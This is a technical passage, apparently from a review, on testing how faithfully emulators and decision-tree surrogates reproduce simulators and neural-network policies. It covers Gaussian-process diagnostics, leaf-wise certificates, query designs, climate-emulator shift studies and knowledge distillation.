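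$$e_j=\frac{\eta(x_j)-m^*(x_j)}{\sqrt{v^*(x_j)}},$$

where $\eta(x_j)$ is the simulator's output. If the emulator is sound, these standardised errors look roughly like draws from a standard normal distribution, and about 5% of them exceed 2 in size. A larger share suggests a fault, and the location of the large errors gives a clue to its cause.

| Pattern in the standardised errors | Likely cause |
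|---|---|
| One isolated large error | The simulator behaves irregularly near that input |
| Large errors of the same sign in one part of the input space | The prior mean is wrong there |
| Large errors mainly close to training runs | The correlation lengths are too long |
| Unusually small errors close to training runs | The correlation lengths are too short |
| Large errors with no clear pattern | The variance is too small |

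Looking at errors one at a time misses some faults, because the emulator also predicts how errors at different points should be related. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes this into account. If $\mathbf{d}$ is the list of raw errors and $V$ is the emulator's covariance matrix for the validation points, the distance is

$$M=\mathbf{d}^\top V^{-1}\mathbf{d},$$

and its expected value is the number of validation points.

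If two validation points each have a predicted variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, errors of +1 and +1 give $M\approx1.05$, while errors of +1 and −1 give $M=20$. The expected value of $M$ is 2. Each error is only one standard deviation, but this correlation means that the two errors should be nearly equal. Their difference has a variance of only 0.2, so a difference of 2 is 4.5 standard deviations. If the emulator were right, $M$ would be 20 or more about once in 22,000 tests.

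*Pivoted Cholesky errors* split this distance into one independent part for each point. The calculation starts with the point that has the largest predicted variance, then repeatedly takes the point with the most variance left after allowing for those already chosen. In the example, an error of +1 at the first point implies an expected error of +0.9 at the second, with a standard deviation of 0.44. An actual error of −1 is 4.4 standard deviations below that. The squares of the two parts are 1 and 19, which add up to the distance of 20. Large values suggest a wrong variance if they come early in the sequence and wrong correlations if they come near the end.

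Bastos and O'Hagan demonstrate the difference on an artificial simulator with two inputs, using 20 training runs and 25 validation points. The squared standardised errors added up to 24.4, close to the expected 25, and 23 of the 25 outputs fell inside their 95% intervals. But the Mahalanobis distance, which also has an expected value of 25, was 70.4. The two largest Cholesky errors came near the end of the sequence, at points where the first input was below 0.2, a range the training runs had not covered well. After 30 more training runs, the estimated correlation length for that input fell from 0.24 to 0.18. On 30 new validation points the distance was 51.1, still about two standard deviations above its expected value.

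Their second example is a real simulator of the light reflected by a plant canopy, with five inputs. An emulator fitted to 150 training runs had a distance of 750 on 100 validation points, mainly because the simulator behaved differently once one input passed 700. The researchers added a curved trend in that input, took the logarithm of the output and moved 50 of the validation points into the training set. The distance on the remaining 50 was 63.9, within the normal range. This second test is weaker than one on new data, because those 50 points had already helped to reveal the problem, but the researchers had no access to the simulator to generate more. mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, a guide published with a software package for emulators, calls for additional validation data after every rebuild.

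Bastos and O'Hagan also say that validation points should cover the whole region of the input space where the emulator is meant to be used, because otherwise it can pass while being wrong in an untested part. Tests of surrogate policies usually break this rule. An agreement rate weights each situation by how often it occurs in ordinary episodes, rather than by how much of the region of use it occupies, as points spread over that region would.

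The mogp-emulator guide notes that passing the tests doesn't prove an emulator is valid, and later use may still expose faults. It treats a result in the outer 5% of either tail of the expected distribution as suggestive of failure, and one in the outer 0.1% as clear evidence. Distances that are too small also count as evidence of failure, because they mean the stated uncertainty is too large.

The tests can also miss a bad emulator when the simulator is random. Baker, Challenor and Eames (2019), in *Diagnostics for Stochastic Emulators*, built an example in which the true average output was a wavy curve and the emulator's was nearly a straight line. The emulator modelled the waves as random noise. At 45% of inputs, the true average lay outside the emulator's 95% interval for the average, yet the emulator passed all the standard checks on 20 validation points. They propose running the simulator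 several times at each validation input and testing the average separately.

Many policies trained with PPO choose actions at random, but the tester can avoid this randomness by reading the action probabilities, which are always the same for a given state. Randomness is still a problem when the tester emulates a quantity that depends on it, such as an episode's return.

### Modelling the gap between a tree and its network

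A decision tree gives no variance for its predictions, so these diagnostics can't test it directly. They could test a Gaussian process fitted to the difference between the tree's outputs and the network's. The scheme below combines the parts just described and is presented without experimental results. A precedent is Kennedy and O'Hagan's calibration method, which corrects an emulator for the discrepancy between a simulator and the real system.

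Suppose the tree gives a score $\hat f_a(s)$ to each action $a$, as a tree fitted to the network's scores would. If the network's score is $f_a(s)$, the gap is

$$g_a(s)=f_a(s)-\hat f_a(s).$$

Let $a$ be the tree's choice in state $s$. The network makes the same choice if, for every other action $b$,

$$\hat f_a(s)-\hat f_b(s)+g_a(s)-g_b(s)>0 .$$

The left-hand side is the network's lead for $a$ over $b$. The policies therefore agree wherever every gap is smaller than half the tree's lead. If the tree outputs only an action, the tester can model the network's lead for that action directly.

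The procedure would run as follows:

1. Choose states throughout the region of use, and record the gap in each one.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the gaps.
3. Record the gaps in a new set of states that also covers the region, and apply the diagnostics.
4. If the model passes, use it to predict the network's lead for the tree's action, with a standard deviation, in any other state of the region.

With two actions, a predicted lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2 imply a 99.4% probability that the policies agree in that state. With a lead of 0.1 and the same standard deviation, the probability is only 69%. A map of these probabilities would show a reader which branches of the tree to rely on. The tester could also draw many complete gap functions from the fitted process and calculate the share of the region where each one implies a disagreement. The spread of those shares would give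 a confidence limit on the disagreement rate.

This would supply all four parts of a certificate. Unlike a conformal interval, whose guarantee is an average over states, it would also give a guarantee for each state separately. However, it requires the much stronger assumption that the gap behaves like a draw from the fitted Gaussian process.

### Differences between networks and simulators

Querying a network takes little compute, so running it and a tree in a particular state is an easy way to check whether they agree there. A model of the gap between them is useful only for claims about regions with too many states to check one by one.

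Querying the policy takes little compute, so the tester can use many validation points, which makes the diagnostics far more sensitive. With 25 validation points and a large training set, the Mahalanobis distance per point has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so only large errors stand out. With 10,000 points it is about 0.014, and a model whose variances are 5% too small would fail clearly. But almost any model will then fail some test. Bastos and O'Hagan accept that an emulator with a very large training set may be good enough despite substantial failures, because its errors can be tiny and still exceed its stated uncertainty. For a surrogate, the tester would have to judge whether the errors are large enough to change the predicted action.

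A more serious difference is that a policy's actions can jump between nearby states, while the covariance above assumes that the output changes smoothly and at a similar rate everywhere. Modelling scores avoids part of the problem, since a ReLU network's scores have kinks but no jumps. The tree's scores still jump at the edge of every leaf, so the gap jumps there too. A tester could fit a separate Gaussian process in each leaf, where the tree's scores are constant. This would be practical for a tree with 16 leaves, but hardly for Farooq and Iqbal's drone trees, which have about 1,800 each. Bastos and O'Hagan mention a similar idea, the treed Gaussian process, for simulators that behave differently in different regions.

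The number of state variables matters even more. The two examples from Bastos and O'Hagan have two and five inputs, while the drone trees use 50 features. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026), a survey of emulators and explanation methods, lists a large number of inputs among the main limits on emulators, because training points become sparser as inputs are added. For example, the covariance formula can be applied to two random states whose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a correlation length of 0.5 for each feature. At the average squared distance, their correlation is 0.26 with two features and about $3\times10^{-15}$ with 50. A query in one state then provides essentially no information about another, unless the gap hardly depends on most of the features.

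Far from the sampled states, the stated variance is just the prior variance. The tester estimates that prior variance from the sampled states, so the intervals elsewhere are right only if the gap between the surrogate and the policy varies as much there as it does in the sample.

The toy Pong controller shows how a Gaussian process can pass validation inside a leaf and still be confidently wrong outside it. In the leaf where the ball is between 10 and 12 and the paddle between 8 and 10, the controller's lead for moving up over staying put is exactly $b-p-1$. A Gaussian process with a linear trend would learn this from a handful of queries and correctly identify where in the leaf the controller stays put. Every validation error inside the leaf would be zero, and so would the estimated variance. With the ball at 5 and the paddle at 10, the model would predict a lead of −6 with no uncertainty.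 The true lead is −1, because one of the controller's hidden units has switched off. The predicted action is still correct, but the estimated variance does not reflect the error in the lead.

### How emulators fare when conditions change

Climate researchers have to rely on emulators in conditions that differ from the training data, because many are built to predict a future climate. Most of their recent emulators are neural networks rather than Gaussian processes, but studies of them are still informative about how much accuracy an emulator loses off-distribution and whether ordinary tests give any warning of the loss.

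*No Epoch Like the Present* (Stanley-Clamp, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) uses the seasons to test emulators under realistic shifts. The emulators predict the effects of small-scale processes, such as clouds and convection, inside a larger climate model. The researchers trained seven kinds of network on one season at a time, in four regions and with three random seeds, which made 336 models. They tested each model on the other three seasons, for 1,008 shifted tests.

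Some seasons are harder to predict than others, whatever the training data. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's error by the error of a model trained on the test season itself. They measured the size of each shift with the energy distance, which compares the distances between two sets of states with the distances within each set. The relative error grew with the shift for every kind of network, but only loosely. The correlation between the shift and the logarithm of the relative error ranged from 0.21 to 0.57, depending on how the researchers grouped the results, so the size of the shift accounted for 4% to 32% of the variation.

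Some of the exceptions have a clear explanation. For radiation, models trained on winter or summer data did better in spring than in autumn, even though spring was further from their training data overall. For the winter-trained models, the output that drove this result depends mainly on temperature and humidity, which are closer to their winter values in spring than in autumn. An overall distance between the sampling distribution and the region of use can mislead in the same way when the target is a policy, because a small change in a variable that the network relies on may alter its actions more than a large change in one that it ignores.

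Stanley-Clamp and colleagues also tested whether performance under one shift predicts performance under another. They trained up to 200 small networks to predict rainfall and compared their errors across seasons with their errors across four decades of climate change. In three of the four regions, networks that performed better in a new season also performed better in the later climate. This supports using one kind of held-out condition to stand in for another that the tester can't reproduce. However, the method ranks models without estimating how large the best one's error will be.

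A simple physical model of radiation with 38 adjustable parameters lost the least accuracy in new seasons, though it was the least accurate in the season it was fitted to. It was robust because its equations, such as the law relating radiation to temperature, are true in every season. Its robustness therefore doesn't imply that a small, readable surrogate will hold up better than a complex one. A decision tree's splits come from the sampled states, and no law guarantees that they match the network's behavior elsewhere.

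An emulator can also lose accuracy when nearly every individual value lies within the training range. Subel and Zanna (2026), in *Paleoclimate Boundary Conditions as an Out-of-Sample Test for the Forced Response*, trained ocean emulators on a simulation of either the pre-industrial climate or the climate of 6,000 years ago, when the Earth's orbit was different. They then gave each emulator the other period's winds, heat flows and sunlight. In every region, at most 0.01% of the earlier climate's temperatures and salinities fell outside the pre-industrial range.

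The emulators reproduced the pattern of the change in the Pacific's seasons well, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.89, but only 0.66 and 0.72 of its true amplitude. When each emulator ran in its own climate, the difference between the two had 1.03 times the true amplitude. The shortfall therefore appeared only under the new conditions, and checking that each variable stayed within its usual range would not have predicted it.

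Ordinary test error didn't reliably predict skill in the new climate either. Subel and Zanna saved their emulators at several stages of training and compared each version's error in the familiar climate with its skill at predicting the response to the new one. For the Atlantic, the rank correlation between the two ranged from +0.7 to −0.5 across four training runs. A positive value means that versions with larger test errors predicted the response better. The two pre-industrial emulators also lost most of their skill late in training. Choosing a surrogate by its agreement rate on held-out episodes, as the last step of DAgger does, may therefore not select the best one off-distribution.

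The same study shows the value of a crude baseline. The emulators tracked an index of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, with correlations above 0.98 in both climates. This was weak evidence that they had learned how the ocean works, because a network given only the surface conditions, and nothing about the state of the ocean, also reproduced the index. The change in the seasons was a much more informative test, since neither this network nor a simple linear formula could reproduce it, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.13. Someone testing a surrogate policy could likewise include a trivial rule, such as always choosing the most common action, to find out whether a given set of states can tell a good surrogate from a poor one.

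Results from a third study seem milder. In *Assessing the Robustness of Climate Foundation Models under No-Analog Distribution Shifts*, Agana Navarro, Wolf and colleagues (2026) trained three emulators on simulations of 1850 to 2014 and tested them on scenarios running to 2100. Under very high emissions, rainfall errors rose by 3.5% to 8.4%. Temperature errors rose by up to 8.2% for ClimaX, a large pretrained model, but fell by 2.7% to 4.6% for the two simpler networks.

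These small changes are poor evidence of robustness. Errors in the familiar climate were already between 0.8 and 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 for the best emulators, and a model that is inaccurate to begin with has less accuracy to lose. The percentages also don't account for some periods being easier to predict, which the researchers suggest may explain why some temperature errors fell. ClimaX's error rose by the largest percentage but was the lowest of the three throughout. A report of how much a surrogate's agreement drops off-distribution should therefore also give its agreement before the drop.

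### Explanations taken from an emulator

Engineers increasingly use emulators to explain simulators as well as to replace them. They fit an emulator to a modest number of simulator runs, then apply a method such as SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each input. Palar and colleagues distinguish these emulators from the simplified, readable proxies used to explain machine-learning models. An emulator may itself be opaque, and they note that it adds another layer of uncertainty and assumptions between the inputs and the physical result.

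The contributions that SHAP calculates in this way describe the emulator. In *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025) stress that the aim is to explain the underlying system, and that many methods don't separate the effects of the data from those of the emulator's own structure. Even an accurate emulator's contributions may not hold for the system, because equally accurate models can rely on different inputs (the Rashomon effect).

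The same caution applies to a Gaussian process that models the gap between a tree and its network. A short correlation length for a variable suggests that the gap depends on that variable, but it does not establish that the network uses the variable and the tree has missed it. A Gaussian process fitted to ordinary Pong matches could attribute the gap to either the ball or the opponent's paddle and predict it equally well.

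Saves and colleagues propose comparing the explanations from several surrogates before trusting any of them. If equally accurate surrogates give different explanations, at least some must be wrong about the system. If the explanations agree, that is weaker evidence that they are correct, because surrogates fitted to the same data can share the same mistake.

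## Choosing the states at which to compare surrogate and network

Surrogates fitted to the same states can share a mistake, and comparing them with the network in new states may expose it. The tester can choose these new states, and the aim is to cover the region of use with a manageable number of queries while avoiding states that could never occur.

### Spreading queries over a region

The simplest design is a grid, which consists of every combination of several levels of each variable. With ten levels each, four variables make 10,000 states, which a network can process in seconds, but the 50 features in the drone trees would make $10^{50}$, too many to query. A grid also repeats values, so if the network uses only one of the four variables, the 10,000 queries test just ten values of it.

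*Latin hypercube sampling* avoids this repetition. For the toy Pong controller, with heights from 0 to 10, a five-state design takes four steps:

1. Divide each variable's range into five equal intervals, with midpoints 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9.
2. List the ball's heights in order: 1, 3, 5, 7, 9.
3. List the paddle's heights in a random order, such as 5, 9, 1, 7, 3.
4. Pair the two lists, which gives the states (1, 5), (3, 9), (5, 1), (7, 7) and (9, 3).

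The controller moves down in (1, 5) and (3, 9), moves up in (5, 1) and (9, 3), and stays in (7, 7). These five queries show all three of its actions, while a grid with the same levels would take 25. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (Deng, Kang and Lin, 2025) describes the general version of this design, which picks a random position in each interval instead of the midpoint. Every interval of every variable contains exactly one point, however many variables there are.

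This guarantees coverage of each variable separately, but not of their combinations. In one of the 120 possible orders, the paddle's heights are also 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, so the ball and paddle are level in every state and a one-leaf tree that always outputs "stay" passes the test. Deng and colleagues warn that the points of a random Latin hypercube can cluster along a diagonal in this way and leave large areas empty.

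*Sequential Designs for Filling Output Spaces* (2023) defines two other designs, both based on distances. A *maximin* design maximizes the smallest distance between any two points. A *minimax* design minimizes the *fill distance*, which is the largest distance from any state in the region to its nearest query. Maximin designs are easier to compute, but they push points to the edges of the region. In an example from the textbook chapter *Space-filling Design*, ten maximin points in a square had only three or four clearly different values of each variable. *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs* (2022) credits Morris and Mitchell with a 1995 compromise, which is to search for a Latin hypercube whose points are far apart.

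The fill distance limits how wrong an interpolation between queries can be. Deng and colleagues present a theorem that bounds the largest error of a Gaussian-process emulator by the product of a constant, a power of the fill distance, and a measure of how complicated the simulator's function is.

In high dimensions the fill distance is large whatever the design. If four variables each run from 0 to 1, querying the centres of 10,000 equal grid cells leaves no state more than 0.1 from a query. With 50 such variables, any million queries leave some state at least 1.36 from the nearest one, because a million balls of any smaller radius have too little total volume to fill the space.

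Space-filling designs are useful for finding disagreements, but if one finds none, the tester can't use the zero-disagreement formula to get a confidence level, because the formula requires independent draws. A tester who wants a confidence level can instead draw states at random from regions chosen using the surrogate's structure.

### Sampling inside each leaf

The path to a leaf is one explanation of the network's behaviour: under these conditions, it takes this action. The zero-disagreement test can certify these explanations one by one. Suppose a tree has 100 leaves, and the tester wants 95% confidence that the disagreement rate is at most 1% in every leaf. Giving each leaf a 0.05% chance of a wrong certificate keeps the total chance at or below 5%. The number of draws per leaf, with no disagreements, must then satisfy

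$$n \ge \frac{\ln(0.05/100)}{\ln(0.99)} \approx 756.3 .$$

So 757 clean draws per leaf are enough, or 75,700 queries for the whole tree. This is an illustration rather than an experimental result.

If the tester took the same number of draws, 75,700, from the states of ordinary play and found no disagreement, the certificate would bound the overall disagreement rate at about 0.004% at most. But a leaf that contains one in 10,000 of those states would receive only seven or eight draws, and the surrogate could be wrong in about 40% of that leaf's states without violating the certificate.

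Many leaves would fail the stricter test. Even a leaf with a true disagreement rate of 0.1% has only a 47% chance of producing 757 draws without a disagreement. But a failure in one leaf doesn't weaken the guarantee for the others, so the tester can still tell a reader which explanations have passed.

Each guarantee holds only for the distribution the tester used inside the leaf. The toy Pong controller disagrees with the earlier move-up leaf in one eighth of the leaf's box, so uniform draws give a disagreement rate of 12.5%. If play reaches this leaf only with gaps between ball and paddle spread evenly from 0 to 2, the rate is 50%, because the controller stays put at gaps of up to 1.

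### Trees built by querying the network

Some methods for fitting trees, such as TREPAN from 1995, already query the network inside each branch. Craven and Shavlik point out in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks* that an ordinary tree runs short of data as it grows, because each split divides the remaining examples. TREPAN generates new examples that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a node and uses the network to label them. It uses at least 1,000 examples, real or generated, to choose each split.

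TREPAN grows the tree where it expects the largest gain in fidelity. It gives each node the score

$$\text{reach} \times (1 - \text{fidelity}),$$

where reach is the share of examples that arrive at the node. A node with a reach of 20% and a fidelity of 90% scores 0.02. A node with a reach of 1% and a fidelity of 50% scores 0.005, so it has to wait, although the tree is wrong there half the time. This is sensible for raising average agreement but not for explaining rare states.

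TREPAN's rule for ending a branch resembles a leaf certificate. It keeps querying until it is 95% confident that the network gives at least 95% of a node's examples the same label. But TREPAN checks repeatedly and stops at the first success, so the true confidence is lower than 95%. The rule also doesn't cover leaves left when the tree reaches its size limit, which was 15 internal nodes in the experiments. On four classification tasks, the finished trees agreed with their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of held-out examples. Those examples came from the original datasets, so the scores don't measure agreement on the examples TREPAN invented.

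*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) describes a way to sample states in deep branches of a tree with fewer draws. It fits a mixture of normal distributions to the training data and draws directly from the part of it inside the node's box. Drawing from the whole distribution and discarding examples that don't reach the node would take about 7.6 million attempts to get 757 usable draws for a leaf that receives one example in 10,000. On the MountainCar task, the paper's tree agreed with the controller in 81.3% of test states, compared with 78.6% for a standard tree.

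They also prove that, with enough samples, the tree approaches the one that the same procedure would build from unlimited data. But a tree of limited size may still match the network poorly, even with unlimited data.

Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Approximation Trees*, address a different problem, which is that two runs of the same method can produce different trees, and so different explanations. At each node, they compare the best split with its rivals and estimate the probability that one of the rivals would score better on a fresh sample. If that probability is too high, they draw more examples. With 1,000 examples, an estimated probability of 20% and a target of 10%, their formula gives a sample size of about 2,300. Halving the difference in quality between two splits roughly quadruples the sample needed.

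In one simulation, researchers built 100 trees from the same random forest (a model that averages many trees). With a limit of a million examples per node, all 100 trees had the same structure, while lower limits produced several different structures. Agreement with the forest averaged about 95% and hardly changed with the limit. For a real depression questionnaire with 836 respondents, they generated up to 500,000 examples per split, and 86 of 100 trees had the same structure. Stability therefore requires many examples, and it can improve without any gain in fidelity.

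Lu and Lee (2022) extended this work in *Distillation Decision Tree* with theorems about when a split stabilizes. If there is a single best split and states are drawn uniformly, the error in the split's position shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of states drawn. But the split converges to the best one for states drawn that way, and drawing them differently can lead just as reliably to a different tree.

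In Pong, the method of drawing states can matter a lot. TREPAN draws each feature separately from its distribution in the training data, so it would put the ball and the opponent's paddle at unrelated heights. That would reveal which height the network's actions depend on. The mixture in the 2017 method would largely preserve the link between the two heights. Zhou and colleagues add random noise to real examples, which would separate the heights only as far as the noise allows. Their test might then need a very large sample, because splits on the two heights would be almost equally good. Needing such a large sample would be a useful warning that the sampled states barely distinguish between two explanations.

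### Searching for disagreements

A sequential design uses the answers so far to choose the next query. The simplest kind needs no model of the network. *Space-filling Design* describes a maximin version in which the points in each new batch lie as far as possible from earlier points and from one another.

A tester can save many queries by concentrating on the boundary between two actions. In the toy leaf, with the paddle fixed at 9.5, the controller stays put when the ball is at 10 and moves up when it is at 12. Querying the midpoint, 11, shows that the switch lies below it, and each further query halves the remaining interval. Ten queries locate the switch to within 0.002, compared with about 1,000 evenly spaced queries. This method assumes there is only one switch. If the controller also changed its action twice between 11 and 12, the tester would miss both changes because the search makes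 no queries in that range.

A Gaussian process fitted to the gap between the tree and the network can be used to balance queries near known boundaries against queries in unexplored areas. One common rule divides the size of the network's predicted lead for an action by its standard deviation and selects the state with the smallest ratio. A predicted lead of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.05 gives a ratio of 2 and a 2.3% chance that the true lead has the opposite sign. A predicted lead of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives a ratio of 1 and a 16% chance, so the rule selects this second state even though its predicted lead is ten times as large.

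Adversarial search drops the aim of covering the region and looks only for failures. Inside a leaf, the tree's action $a$ is fixed, so the search tries to make

$$f_b(s)-f_a(s)$$

positive for some other action $b$, where $f$ gives the network's scores. The gradient of this difference shows which small change to the state would raise it most. The search follows the gradient from many random starting points and stays inside the leaf's box. Any positive value is a disagreement that the tester can confirm by running both policies.

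A failed search is much harder to interpret. It shows that one procedure, from certain starting points and with a limited number of steps, found no disagreement. It doesn't prove that none exist, as a completed solver query could, or estimate how common they are. If 299 random starts all fail, the tester can be 95% confident that at most 1% of starts would lead this search to a disagreement. But the policies may still differ in an area the search rarely enters, for example because the scores around it are too flat for the gradient to guide the search there.

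The tester can measure how good a search is by training copies of the network to act differently in small, known areas and counting how many of those areas the search finds. If it finds most of them, a later failure to find disagreement between the surrogate and the original network is stronger evidence that they agree, at least for differences similar to the planted ones.

Both kinds of search favour states where the surrogate and network are likely to disagree, so the share of disagreements among their queries will usually overstate the overall disagreement rate. To estimate the agreement rate, the tester needs a separate random sample of states.

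### States that could never occur

One objection to invented states is that many of them are impossible. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured this problem for *local surrogates*, which explain a model's output for one input. A typical method makes many altered copies of the input, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Burger added independent random noise to five numerical features from a census dataset, and 72.9% of the altered records broke a physical constraint. The features included capital gains and capital losses, which the dataset records as separate amounts that cannot be negative.

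If a person has no capital gains or losses, random noise makes each value negative half the time, so at least one is negative in 75% of the copies. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no violations.

Preserving correlations helps avoid combinations of values that are possible but unusual. The radius and perimeter of cell nuclei in breast tumours, for example, are almost perfectly correlated. A detector flagged 66.4% of the copies with independent noise as unusual, compared with 11.7% of those with correlated noise.

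Impossible states can also make a certificate misleading. Suppose 73% of the draws are impossible states and the certificate allows disagreement on 1% of all draws. Every disagreement could fall on a possible state, and the disagreement rate among possible states would then be 3.7%.

For a policy, the natural reply is to let the environment produce the states. A tester can do this in several ways:

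- *Altered starts*: begin episodes in unusual positions, such as with the drones in a tight cluster.
- *Perturbed actions*: occasionally replace the network's action with a random one, then give control back to the network and compare the two policies as it recovers.
- *Changed dynamics*: alter the environment itself, for example by freezing the opponent, adding friction or breaking a sensor.

States reached by running the simulator obey its rules, which is hard to ensure when choosing 50 features by hand. But the starting position must also be possible, and a changed rule is relevant only if something like it could happen in use. The simulator may also model the real system poorly in unusual conditions.

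These methods reach different states. If the tester replaces 5% of actions, a state that requires ten replacements in a row will come up at most about once in $10^{13}$ attempts. Starting an episode in that state is far easier, if the simulator allows it. In Pong, perturbing the agent's actions wouldn't separate the ball from the opponent's paddle, but freezing the opponent would. States with the two far apart are therefore practically impossible in the ordinary game, but they are realistic for someone who wants to know how the network handles a broken opponent.

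### Averages that hide the explained state

Even when every state is possible, an average can be uninformative about the states a reader cares about. Burger trained a small neural network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points and chose 50 points where it was almost undecided. For each, Burger fitted a local surrogate to 3,000 nearby points and tested it on 4,500 others. Both models output a probability, so Burger measured disagreement as the squared difference between the two.

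Burger also calculated *Target-Model Skill*, which compares the surrogate $g$ with a simple reference $r$:

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\text{disagreement of } g \text{ with the network}}{\text{disagreement of } r \text{ with the network}} .$$

A perfect match scores 1, and a surrogate no better than the reference scores 0. The reference here always predicted the network's average probability on the fitting points.

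| Distance from the explained point | Share of test points | Squared disagreement | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| 0.7 or more | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All distances | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The surrogates were least accurate near the points they were supposed to explain. At the points themselves, their probabilities were off by 0.19 on average. The overall score did not reflect this because only 4.3% of the test points were close by. All 50 explained points lay on the boundary between the network's two answers, where a simple formula fits worst, so the pattern may be weaker elsewhere. But people often want explanations for such borderline decisions.

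The skill score would also be useful for policy trees. If a baseline that always chose the most common action agreed with a drone's network 95% of the time, a tree with 97.9% agreement would have a skill score of only 0.58.

In another experiment, Burger changed how the method sampled points around 250 census records. Drawing a second sample from the same pool changed the most important feature in 8% of the explanations. Shuffling the features within the sample changed it in 16% to 20%. Average disagreement with the model stayed between 0.0064 and 0.0066. Good agreement therefore did not determine which feature the explanation should emphasise.

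### Designing the data for fitting

The choice of states also affects how good a surrogate can be. Climate emulators have a problem similar to the one in Pong. In the standard scenarios for future emissions, greenhouse gases and other pollutants tend to rise and fall together, so an emulator can predict their combined effect without learning the effect of each one.

In *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026) designed better training scenarios by computer. They began with an arbitrary emissions path, ran a simple climate model on it and trained an emulator on the result. They then measured the emulator's error on a set of target scenarios, calculated how each part of the path had affected that error, adjusted the path and repeated the process.

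An emulator trained on one optimised scenario had a lower error than one trained on six standard scenarios, even on those six. It also separated the effects of different pollutants, while the other emulator overestimated the cooling caused by sulfur. These comparisons somewhat favour the new method, because the targets used to design the optimised scenario included many of the test scenarios.

A fairer test used a more complex climate model that had not been used in the design. With only carbon dioxide varying, training on one optimised scenario reduced the emulator's error on a second set of policy scenarios by 26.8% compared with training on the standard six, and training on two reduced it by 32.6%. The emulator trained on the standard six still performed best on those six.

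The best training scenarios were unrealistic. In one, annual emissions swung between −46 and 146 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. Unrealistic inputs can therefore be useful for fitting an emulator, though they would be a poor basis for reporting its accuracy. This may hold only partly for policies, because a climate model's equations still apply under extreme emissions, but a network's action in an impossible state may have little to do with its actions in possible ones.

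The method also requires calculating how a small change in the training data affects the fitted model. That works for a neural emulator, but such a change can make a tree split on a different variable, so a tester would need a different search or a smoother surrogate, such as a linear formula.

The choice of targets also matters. When Womack and colleagues designed a scenario with several pollutants around two idealised experiments, the emulator's typical error across all the scenario sets was far higher than with the standard six. Designing training states around a frozen opponent could likewise make the tree worse in ordinary play. The final comparison with the network should therefore cover both ordinary play and play against a frozen opponent, using states not used in the design.

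## Controlled experiments on fidelity under shifted inputs

Several research groups have compared a surrogate with its original model on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Most used classifiers or small language models instead of policies, which makes it easier to control how the unfamiliar inputs differ. Their results are hard to interpret without knowing how well the surrogate matches the original on familiar inputs, where the match is often worse than one might expect.

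### Disagreement without any shift

In *knowledge distillation*, one neural network, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured how often the two gave the same top answer in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*. With small networks for recognising handwritten digits, agreement on test images exceeded 99%. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, a student with the same architecture as its teacher agreed with it on fewer than 80% of test photographs. When the teacher was an ensemble of five networks, the best of many training recipes reached 86% agreement.

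A student with the teacher's architecture could match the teacher perfectly by having the same weights, so a lack of capacity can't explain the disagreement. The training images might have provided too little information about the teacher's behaviour on other images, or the training procedure might have failed to make the student match the teacher even on the training images.

The evidence suggested that the student disagreed with its teacher mainly because of the training procedure. In a simplified experiment with smaller networks, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of its own training data after 300 passes through it, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at weights partway between random values and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way toward the teacher still often disagreed with it after training, but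 one that started three eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement. A closely matching student therefore existed, but training from an ordinary starting point did not find it.

Training the student on a wider range of images had mixed effects. Artificial photographs that resembled the real ones raised agreement on test data but made the teacher harder to match on the training data. Random noise and unrelated images lowered agreement on ordinary photographs. Adding unusual states to a surrogate's fitting data may likewise lower its agreement with the policy on ordinary states.

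Decision trees don't have this exact problem, since a deep enough tree can memorise any set of distinct states. But a readable tree is small, and the usual algorithms choose its splits one at a time without going back to improve earlier ones, so it too can disagree with its network on the states used to fit it. A tester should therefore measure agreement on the fitting states, on fresh states from the same distribution and on shifted states, because only the drop in agreement between fresh and shifted states is evidence about the shift.

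Stanton and colleagues also introduced a control that studies of surrogate policies could copy. Two good models often agree because both are usually right. If one is 75% accurate and the other 95%, they must agree on at least 70% of inputs, even if neither learned from the other. To control for this, the researchers trained another student on a different teacher and compared it with the original teacher. This student often agreed with the original teacher nearly as well as that teacher's own student did. The equivalent for a policy would be a tree distilled from a separately trained network for the same task. If that tree matched the target network as well as the surrogate did, the surrogate's agreement rate would mostly reflect the task and would provide little evidence that the surrogate had captured anything particular to the target network.

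Stanton and colleagues found that students closer to the teacher were not always more accurate, but later work qualified this. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) gave students less data than their teachers had and found a strong positive correlation between agreement and the accuracy gained from distillation, though agreement never reached 100%. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) notes that such studies have not led to a general norm for reporting what a student fails to reproduce.

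### Simplified Transformers on brackets and code

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of a shift directly in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small Transformers to predict the closing bracket in sequences such as `([]{})`, with 20 bracket types nested up to ten deep. In these networks, each position in a sequence draws information from earlier ones through a step called attention.

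The networks had two layers. The first seemed to compute how deeply nested each position was, and the second seemed to use that depth to find the most recent unclosed bracket. The second layer did this by comparing a list of 32 numbers at the current position (the query) with a similar list at each earlier position (the key).

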